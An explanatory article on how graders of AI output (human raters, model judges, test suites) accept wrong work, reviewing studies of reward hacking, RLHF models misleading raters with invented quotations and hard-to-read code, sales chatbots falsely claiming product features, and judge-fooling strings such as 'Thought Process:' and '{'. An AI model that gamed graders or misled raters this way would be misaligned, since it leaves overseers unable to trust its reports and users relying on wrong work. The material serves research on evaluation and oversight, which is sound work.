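# Outputs That Pass Inspection but Fail in Use, and How Graders Can Catch Them

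## How outputs are graded and how graders go wrong

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write computer programs, mathematical proofs, research plans and engineering designs, often faster than people can study them. Before anyone relies on such an output, a *grader* has to decide whether it is acceptable. The grader can be a person, another AI model, a suite of software tests or a program that checks proofs. Some of the most serious mistakes graders make are approving work that later fails in use. Developers also train AI systems on graders' verdicts, so a grader's errors can affect what the next version of a system produces.

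A short Python function shows how a faulty output can pass grading. It should return the longest word in a list, the first one if several tie, and an empty string if the list contains no words.

```python
def longest(words):
    best = words[0]
    for word in words[1:]:
        if len(word) > len(best):
            best = word
    return best
```

The function's names are clear and its loop is right. It returns "abc" for the list "a", "abc" and "three" for the list "one", "three", "six". It crashes on an empty list because its second line tries to read the first word.

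Language models make errors of this sort. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined model-written programs that passed the standard tests for a set of coding exercises but failed a larger set of tests. One program, meant to remove the odd-length words from a list and sort the rest, crashed when the list was empty. Another turned decimal numbers into whole numbers, which the standard tests could not reveal because they contained only whole numbers.

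### Four kinds of check

The sentence that describes the task for `longest` is its *specification*, the written statement of what an output must do. A grader can check the function against it in four broad ways.

In a *judgment-based check*, a person or a model reads the function and gives a verdict without running it. Readers can notice things that no test measures, such as whether the code is clear or the approach sensible. But they can only imagine how the function behaves, and someone who pictures an ordinary list while following the loop will easily miss the line that crashes. Models can also read far more answers than experts can. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The team could not have checked every answer by hand,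 so a model read them first. Experts also disagree. Of five mathematicians who graded one of the proofs, four accepted it and one found a key step too loose, and debate did not resolve the disagreement.

An *execution-based check* runs the function and compares the results with the expected ones. It tests real behaviour, but only on the chosen inputs. `longest` would pass on the two lists above and fail on an empty one. Somebody has to write the tests and pay for the computing, and the suites people use can contain few tests. MBPP, a common set of short Python exercises, has about 3 tests per task, while its extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 (Zhang, 2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*). For a research plan or an engineering design, execution means doing the work or simulating it. Doing the work can cost far more than the plan did, and a simulation can't reveal problems caused by factors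 its builders left out.

A *formal check* can cover every input at once. Someone writes the specification in a logical language, and a program verifies a proof that the function satisfies it. For `longest`, the proof would fail at the second line, since nothing guarantees that the list has a first word. Most of the work is in writing the specification and the proof. Feng and colleagues point out a further obstacle in mathematics, which is that only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, so a prover has little to build on. A formal check also can't show that the specification is right. If the specification covered only lists with at least one word, the proof would succeed, but the function would still crash when a user gave it an empty list.

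In an *adversarial check*, a person or program searches for an input, an argument or an attack that makes the output fail. A tester would try `longest` on an empty list, a single word, a tie, ten million words, and a list with a number in it. One genuine failure proves the function wrong. If the search finds none, the function may be sound, or the search may have been too short or too narrow, and a longer search takes more work. The tester also needs a specification to know what counts as a failure. As Stroebl and colleagues note, coding exercises often leave the treatment of unusual inputs ambiguous.

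### Error rates

A *false positive* is a wrong output that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. A *false negative* is a correct output that the grader rejects, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects.

Automatic graders can err by rejecting correct outputs or by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such graders used in training. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". On one benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, such a program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Software tests tend to accept faulty programs because they leave some inputs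 untested. But when a language model wrote new tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a grader examines and who built it than on its type.

### Correct, approved and rewarded

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that separately measured whether an output is correct, whether a person approves of it, and how well it scores on a cheap stand-in for that person. Developers want correctness, but establishing it may take several experts with no time limit. Approval usually comes from one person in a hurry, who may miss subtle errors and favour answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Even hurried people are too expensive to consult at every step of training, so developers build a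 stand-in, such as a model that predicts human ratings or a few simple tests like those a reviewer would write. The stand-in inherits the reviewers' weaknesses. `longest` is incorrect, but it would score full marks on a stand-in made of its two tests and would probably win a quick reader's approval.

The stand-in matters because models are trained to score well on it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output gets a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (*RLHF*), the reward comes from human ratings, usually through a model that has learned to imitate them. Developers can also take the reward from answer keys, software tests or other automatic checks.

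*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, distinguishes exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, tampering with the environment the output runs in, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It warns against combining these into one rate.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) makes this idea precise for a grader that never rejects correct work. Let p be the share of outputs that the grader accepts, and q the share of those accepted outputs that are wrong. Correct outputs make up p(1 − q) of the total. Training pushes p up, but if q rises fast enough, p(1 − q) falls. Suppose p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%. The reward increases by more than half, but correct outputs fall from 45% to 40% of the total. Moya and colleagues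 prove that this decline cannot be detected from the training record alone, because the record contains only the grader's verdicts and would look the same if every accepted output were correct. Detecting it requires outside information, such as an audit of some accepted outputs.

The problem is older than AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when pressure is placed on them "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Passing two tests is fair evidence about a programmer who has never seen them, but much weaker evidence about a system rewarded thousands of times in training for passing them.

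### When correct outputs are rare

Even without training against the grader, a grader with a low false-positive rate can leave a user with mostly wrong outputs. For example, a grader that accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones will accept more wrong outputs than correct ones if fewer than about 9.5% of the outputs it grades are correct.

| Correct outputs in 1,000 | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
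|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 190 | 80 | 80 of 270, about 30% |
| 20 (2%) | 19 | 98 | 98 of 117, about 84% |

The grader is equally good in both rows. It passes nearly all the correct outputs and a tenth of the wrong ones, but the harder tasks produce so many wrong outputs that the wrong ones it passes outnumber the correct ones.

Something similar happened with the Erdős problems, where the model that did the first reading passed 212 of the 700 answers. People reached a definite verdict on 200 of those and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but relied on an interpretation of the problem that Erdős had not intended, and the remaining 13 (6.5%) solved the intended problem. These figures are not enough to calculate the model's false-positive rate, because Feng and colleagues report human grades only for answers that the model had passed. A good grader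 could produce the same figures on very hard problems as a poor grader would on easier ones.

At the 2% level, a single attempt ends in an accepted wrong output 9.8% of the time and an accepted correct one 1.9% of the time, and the grader rejects the remaining 88.3%. Suppose the system can make up to 20 independent attempts at each task, stopping at the first acceptance. The chance that the grader rejects all 20 is 0.883 to the power 20, or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, the accepted output is still wrong with 84% probability. Retrying therefore raises the chance of ending with an accepted wrong output from about 10% to about 77%, and the chance of ending with an accepted correct one by the same factor, from about 2% to 15%.

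Tasks vary in difficulty, so an output accepted after several rejections is less trustworthy than one accepted early. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures they observed for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on coding exercises. They treat 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of attempts succeeding, and the rest as hard, with 13% succeeding. They assume the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. Under these assumptions, a program accepted at the first attempt is wrong about 16% of the time, at the second attempt 42%, and at the third 58%. In their experiments, when accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best policy for all four language models they compared was to stop within five attempts, even if computing was free.

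Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same trend in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic grader had accepted. When it took two attempts to get an accepted answer, 28% of the accepted answers were wrong. This rose to 35% when it took three or four attempts, and 49% when it took five to eight. When two language models did the same rechecking, they marked only 24% and 13% of the answers in this last group as wrong.

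The 77% in the worked example depends heavily on the attempts being independent. As Zhang points out, a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time it appears, so errors cluster in particular tasks. In an extreme case with the same average rates, the tests accept every wrong program for one task in ten and none for the other nine. Twenty attempts then end in an accepted wrong program only about 10% of the time, hardly more often than one attempt does, while the share ending in an accepted correct program rises to about 29%. Actual suites probably fall between the two cases, and a user can't tell where from an average false-positive rate.

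### Selecting and training

When a system makes repeated attempts, the grader selects among outputs the system would have produced anyway. Training changes which outputs the system produces, so it can also change the grader's false-positive rate, because that rate depends on which wrong outputs the grader receives.

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and its errors are random. Correct outputs then earn an average reward of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.10, so training favours correct outputs, even when only 2% of outputs are correct and most accepted outputs are wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, with random errors, training improves the model as long as the grader accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones. But suppose the 10% comes from a single trick that appears in a tenth of wrong outputs and is always accepted. Outputs with the trick earn 1.00,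 more than correct outputs earn on average, so training can favour the trick. As Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) stress in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, training reinforces a flaw only when the model produces it and the grader accepts it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built graders with deliberate errors and used them to train models on decimal arithmetic. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and still did mostly correct sums, but its accuracy stalled below the level reached with an accurate grader. When the word was "python", the model began writing code-like text with invented results. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate grader. Egashira and colleagues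 also found that accuracy can collapse in this way even when the grader's false-positive rate is very low at the start of training.

Training against a faulty grader does not always turn out this way. Zhang trained two versions of a small coding model on 250 MBPP tasks, one with the original tests as reward and the other with the extra tests from MBPP+. The original tests inflated the training reward by about 8 percentage points, but on new tasks the two versions ended only 0.2 points apart. Inspection showed that nearly half of the false positives that earned a reward were actually wrong code. But these errors were as frequent in the first steps as later, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang takes this as a sign that training selected existing errors and taught no new ones, at least in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters over 400 training steps. Selection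 alone can also inflate scores. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), picking the best of 16 attempts by a model's score reproduced the inflated scores that training had produced. To find out what training added, an investigator therefore has to put the untrained system's outputs through the same grader.

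## Training on human approval: an experiment and its disputed result

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human approval alone. In this early form of RLHF, a person watched pairs of short clips of a robot's behaviour and picked the better one. About 900 choices, less than an hour of one person's time, were enough to teach a robot a backflip. But according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot meant to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The team fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help raters judge depth.

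Trying harder would not have helped those raters much, because a real grasp and a fake one look nearly the same from a single camera angle and so earn nearly the same reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about the theory of raters who see only part of what happens, uses the robot hand to illustrate a general risk that RLHF can encourage bad behaviour if it can look better to raters than it is. Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens to language models under ordinary training, and they measured the effect on people.

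### The experiment

The first task came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages that average roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Wen and colleagues cut the answer options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five readers with no time limit had determined the correct answers. The second task came from APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

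The team used Llama-2-7B to answer the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write the programs. Both are small models with about 7 billion parameters each. The team first trained each model to imitate sample answers, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

For QuALITY, the team tried two reward models. A task-specific one imitated people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. A general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies and choose the better. For APPS, there were too few human verdicts to learn from, so the team studied how its raters worked. The raters mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers. The team therefore set the reward to 1 for a program that passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 for any other. This reward correlated with the raters'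 verdicts almost as well as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63). True correctness had a lower correlation with their verdicts, at 0.49.

Wen and colleagues used the reward models and the two tests only for training, and measured the results with human raters. They kept 35 of the 45 experienced readers they had hired for QuALITY and 10 of the 20 students with Python experience they had hired for APPS, dropping those who agreed with everything, submitted chatbot-style verdicts or wrote broken tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of a model they were judging. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. The programmers could run the code on tests of their own. The readers had the passage on screen, but a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so in three minutes they could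 only search it for the relevant part.

### What the raters approved

Raters approved more of the outputs after training, but correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues report that it fell by 1.8 points on QuALITY with the general reward.

| Before and after training | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
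| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Raters' false-positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed does not explain the increase. An error rate of 58.5% is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

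Reduced effort by the raters doesn't appear to explain the rise in errors. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the result wasn't due to a few easily misled people. However, the programming result rests on only ten people, and its p-value of 0.049 is just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

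After training, the model argued more persuasively for its wrong answers on QuALITY. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or supported the other option. When asked about the effects of open-access publishing, the trained model made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up. It defended one option throughout, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched to defending the other. The trained model's faulty reasoning about causes was also harder to spot.

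On APPS, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one pair of wrong programs, the earlier model's passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed only 32.6%. The rater read the earlier model's program and rejected it, because its clear structure made a missing condition easy to see. The rater could not follow the trained model's program, so they wrote three tests and approved it when it passed them all. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

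As a control, the team trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate grew far less than it had with training on human approval. The larger increase therefore seems to have come from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong outputs with a *probe*, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. Probes had scored 99.3%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%, when used on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the model trained on human approval, the probe did no better than chance. One possible reason is that a planted trigger gives a model two distinct modes of behaviour for a probe to separate, while a model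 that gives wrong but plausible answers may have only one.

### Missing stories

Wen and colleagues attributed all this to a standard RLHF pipeline, and their paper appeared at ICLR 2025 with the same headline figures. At ICLR 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training code explain much of the result. They had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning the code for QuALITY with the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A for some models and B for others. The starting model had already chosen B in 88.5% of cases.

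Chandna and colleagues traced this to the input. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 can process 4,096. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a stronger model, the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to determine the answer. It was not enough for 86 to 88% of the questions. This figure relies on GPT-4o's judgment, but GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

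The reward had a similar fault, because during reinforcement learning both reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. The task-specific one was also trained without the stories. An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without a story, but it lists the language model's inputs the same way, so readers could hardly have noticed the fault.

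Chandna and colleagues then changed three things. They switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can process far longer texts. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. They also rewrote the prompts so that the language model reasoned before answering and the reward model could identify which quotations came from the story. The reward hacking disappeared, and accuracy rose with the reward over training, from 49% to 72%.

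This does not quite show that the missing stories caused the reward hacking, which the team defined as rising reward with falling accuracy. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet they still saw no reward hacking. Something about the new model or prompts was therefore enough to remove the pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the statement in their summary that the missing text explained it entirely. The pattern is also an insensitive measure. In the original run, accuracy fell from roughly 52% to 50%, and with two options, a model that is already guessing has little accuracy to lose. Its arguments could become more persuasive without any fall in accuracy, and only human raters could reveal that.

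The re-examination did not include human raters, and the team did not retrain with the task-specific reward or on APPS. Each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days, and the team had an academic budget. They inspected the APPS code and found that it cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. Such a tight limit could reward dense programs, which might explain some of the tangled logic. Even so, they write in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the re-examination, that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults accounted for most of the effect on programming.

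In a reply included in that version, Wen and colleagues say they limited the reward model's information on purpose, because real raters with little time cannot check a long article for every answer. They add that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded deception as such, and they consider the gap between the flawed reward and real human raters large enough to call the effect on people unintended. They accept that others may draw the line between intended and unintended effects elsewhere. They describe the work as a *model organism*, a system built to show a fault so that researchers can study it.

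The reply makes a fair case for a grader with limited information, since real raters often lack the time to check. But someone with three minutes and a passage can at least search it for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research as precedent, but according to Chandna and colleagues, the judges in that research who lacked the full story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The reply gives no comparable reason for withholding the story from the model that had to answer, other than saving computation. If the experiment is a model organism, it shows what RLHF can do under certain faults, which is a smaller claim than the one in the paper. A commenter on the longer version points out that other researchers had accepted the larger claim and cited the experiment as a natural example of misalignment.

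### What a grader without the facts can reward

A grader can only reward differences it can detect. If two arguments look equally good and only the story shows which is true, a grader without the story must give them the same score. It can learn at most how often arguments of that kind have come with correct answers.

Suppose that, in a reward model's training data, 70% of arguments containing a specific quotation defend the correct answer, compared with 50% of those without one. If the reward model can't check quotations against the story, its best estimate of the chance that an argument defends the correct answer is 0.7 with a quotation and 0.5 without. Now suppose it trains a language model that can't see the story either and is correct half the time whatever it does. The language model can raise its average reward from 0.5 to 0.7 by putting a quotation, real or invented, in every argument,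 without being correct any more often.

Giving the story only to the language model would not fix this. The model could then find the correct answer, but it would be rewarded for doing so only when that answer also made a better-sounding argument. A grader who has the story and uses it can reward correctness itself. Time limits have an effect similar to withholding the story, because graders cannot check an answer against a passage they have no time to consult.

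Much of the human evidence still holds despite the dispute. The raters judged complete answers with the whole passage on screen, and complete programs that they could run, so the faults in the training inputs do not invalidate their verdicts. They approved more of the trained models' wrong outputs on the same questions, despite bonuses for accuracy. The dispute undermines the claim that standard RLHF produced those outputs. For QuALITY, that claim rests on a setup in which the model usually lacked the information to answer and the reward model could not check the answer. The control run, which used true correctness as the reward, complicates this objection a little. If it used the same shortened stories, the model could still learn something from them that it did not learn when trained with the reward models.

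The APPS result is better supported. Its reward came from running programs on real tests, which were correct for what they covered, but the model exploited the fact that there were only two. Raters then wrote similarly simple tests, and the programs passed those too. The size of the effect will remain uncertain, though, until somebody retrains the model with complete problem descriptions and a longer output limit.

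### Later studies with people

Several 2025 studies tested parts of the argument on real people. None repeated the whole experiment, which would require training a model on a reward learned from ordinary human preferences and asking new raters to judge the correctness of its answers before and after training.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment, which used a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer could see only some of them and had to ask about the rest. This avoids the main objection to the QuALITY experiment, because the chatbot had the product information. The team trained one version of Llama-3-8B on ratings given at the end of the conversation. For a second version, the rater first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase. A larger language model played the rater in both cases. Then 200 people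 tried the chatbots, rated the service, learned whether their purchase met their requirement, and rated the service again.

| Result with real customers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
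| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On the usefulness scale, buying nothing scores 0 and buying something unsuitable scores −1. The first chatbot left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Customers' immediate ratings could not distinguish it from the second chatbot, but the outcomes they learned later could. The trial had no untrained chatbot for comparison, so it shows the effect of changing what the rater knows rather than the effect of RLHF as a whole.

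A second study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared models from the same shop before and after training on immediate satisfaction. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the share of replies claiming that it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still tell what was true about as well as before, but its claims had become less closely connected to what it judged to be true. A language model both supplied the training feedback and classified the replies, so the study is evidence about training on a rater who lacks the facts, but not direct evidence about human raters.

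*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides much more evidence from people, on political topics. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with models instructed to persuade them. The team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, software chose the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. This made two open Llama models more persuasive by 2.3 percentage points on average, though the gain for leading commercial models was much smaller. Across the study, the methods that increased persuasion also reduced factual accuracy. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. With that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under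 other instructions. Conversations averaged nine minutes, too short to check so many claims. Persuasion was the stated goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it would emerge by accident, but it shows that selecting for a human reaction can favour material that people have no time to verify.

Models can also easily mislead people without being trained on human approval. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz for a reward while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for particular answers. Their accuracy rose when it argued for correct answers and fell when it argued for wrong ones. In both cases, it was more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to persuade, although its advantage faded over repeated interactions. Some of the false positives in any approval experiment therefore probably come from how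 persuasive the model was before that training.

The design of a rating task also adds errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people reviewing labels suggested by an AI system. When reviewers had to supply a correction for each label they rejected, they corrected fewer labels and let more errors stand. Reviewers with a more favourable view of AI also missed more errors. A rater who has all the facts may still approve a wrong output because rejecting it takes more work.

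## Model judges that accept wrong answers

A *model judge* is a language model that grades outputs. In mathematics and science, its task looks easy because it reads a correct reference answer along with the question and the response. It outputs YES if the response's final answer matches the reference in meaning and NO if it doesn't, and during training these become rewards of 1 and 0. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found that programs with fixed matching rules rejected 14% of correct answers to mathematics problems. A model trained with a judge rechecking the rejected answers reached 57.3% accuracy, compared with 55.0% without the judge.

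Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run in which this kind of judge failed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the ten times larger Qwen2.5-72B as judge. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses were just "Thought Process:", and most of the others were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

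Zhao and colleagues then tested judge models from 2024 and 2025 by giving them ten such strings as responses to questions from five benchmarks. The strings included a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one benchmark |
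|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted the strings more often than those with 7 to 14 billion, which combined good judgment with few false positives. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero, which fits this explanation. On open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need to see such questions to tell whether two answers are equivalent. Asking judges to reason first and taking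 the majority of five verdicts helped in some settings and hurt in others.

Prompt wording probably also explains why the same Qwen2.5-72B did much better in tests by Huang and colleagues, where it accepted answers made of empty symbols only 0.4% of the time. Their prompt left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. A false-positive rate therefore applies to a judge together with its prompt, and needs to be measured again when the prompt changes.

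### A better judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues trained a small judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on examples of correct grading to improve its grading. They tested the resulting model, R1-Distill-Verifier, on answers that a rule-based program had not accepted. It accepted 62% of the correct answers, up from 49% before the training, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

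Huang and colleagues then used each judge to train a model. With the improved judge, the reward jumped after about 450 steps, while the reward GPT-4o would have given the same responses later fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. This didn't happen with the original judge, even though it accepted 23.6% of empty-symbol answers in direct tests. They suggest that the model was too weak to exploit the original judge's flaws. Knowing which wrong answers a judge accepts doesn't by itself show which flaws a model will find during training.

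### Exposure

To predict which flaw a model will exploit first, Lyu and colleagues multiply how often the model produces each flaw by how often the judge accepts it. A flaw's *propensity* is the share of the model's responses that show it before training. Its *exposure* is the average number of responses with that flaw that would earn a reward in one training step:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate

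Their runs used 256 responses per step, eight for each of 32 problems. In one run, two flaws competed, a claim of authority ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct.") and a promise of a proof ("Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems").

| | Claim of authority | Promise of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Responses per step with the flaw | 5.5 | 1.5 |
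| Judge's false-positive rate | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The judge was more likely to accept a promise of a proof than a claim of authority, but the model claimed authority so much more often that those claims would earn more than twice as many rewards. The model did exploit the claim of authority first, at step 60.

To test the idea more widely, Lyu and colleagues collected 14 patterns of this kind and measured how often seven judges accepted each one. The model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced a pattern on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the team planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training examples, and the team rotated these shares across three starting models so that a pattern common in one was rare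 in another. This separated how often the model produced a pattern from how often the judge accepted it.

In 36 main runs of 300 steps each, the team counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that used it and passed the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The pattern that the model exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. In five runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. A doubling of exposure also predicted roughly half as many steps before exploitation began. In six further runs with only two planted patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, the model always exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first.

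Exposure also explains why Huang and colleagues found that the more accurate of two judges was exploited more often. On ordinary responses, R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate than the judge it came from (97.9% against 93.3%). But it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original judge, and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 37%. When the same three starting models were trained on the same hard problems with each judge, they exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the original judge in one. Ordinary responses contain few strings like "{", so accuracy on them is weak evidence of how a judge will treat such strings once training makes them common.

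The main weakness of this evidence is that the patterns were planted. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation, and the 12 runs that did show it shared only three starting models. The experiments used a single model of 1.5 billion parameters on problems with whole-number answers, and a larger model might find flaws outside the 14 patterns. However, the models in the earlier experiments by Zhao, Huang and their colleagues found "Thought Process:" and "{" without planting.

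### Why hard problems invite exploitation

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In the 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, there was none. Lyu and colleagues trace the difference to the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (*GRPO*), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. Each step works as follows:

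1. The model writes a group of responses to the same problem, eight in these runs.
2. The judge gives each response a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. This gives the response's *advantage*.
4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage produces a stronger push.

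Let q be the share of the eight responses that the judge accepts. The average reward is then q, so an accepted response is 1 − q above the average and a rejected one is q below it. There are 8q accepted responses and 8(1 − q) rejected ones, so the squared differences from the average add up to

8q(1 − q)² + 8(1 − q)q² = 8q(1 − q)

The standard deviation is the square root of this sum after dividing it by 7, one less than the size of the group. The advantage of an accepted response is therefore

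(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

On a hard problem where the judge accepts one response in eight, q is 1/8 and the advantage is √6.125, or about 2.47. On an easy problem where it accepts six in eight, q is 6/8 and the advantage is √0.292, or about 0.54. If "{" is among the accepted responses, it is reinforced about 4.6 times as strongly on the hard problem. In the actual runs, vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of early responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% to easy ones, which made the average reinforcement about 2.6 times as strong on hard problems.

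Training reinforces a flaw on average only if the judge accepts responses with that flaw more often than it accepts the group's responses overall. The claim of authority, which the judge accepts 61% of the time, does much better than average where the judge accepts 20% of responses. Where the judge accepts 65%, honest attempts do slightly better, and training tends to discourage the claim.

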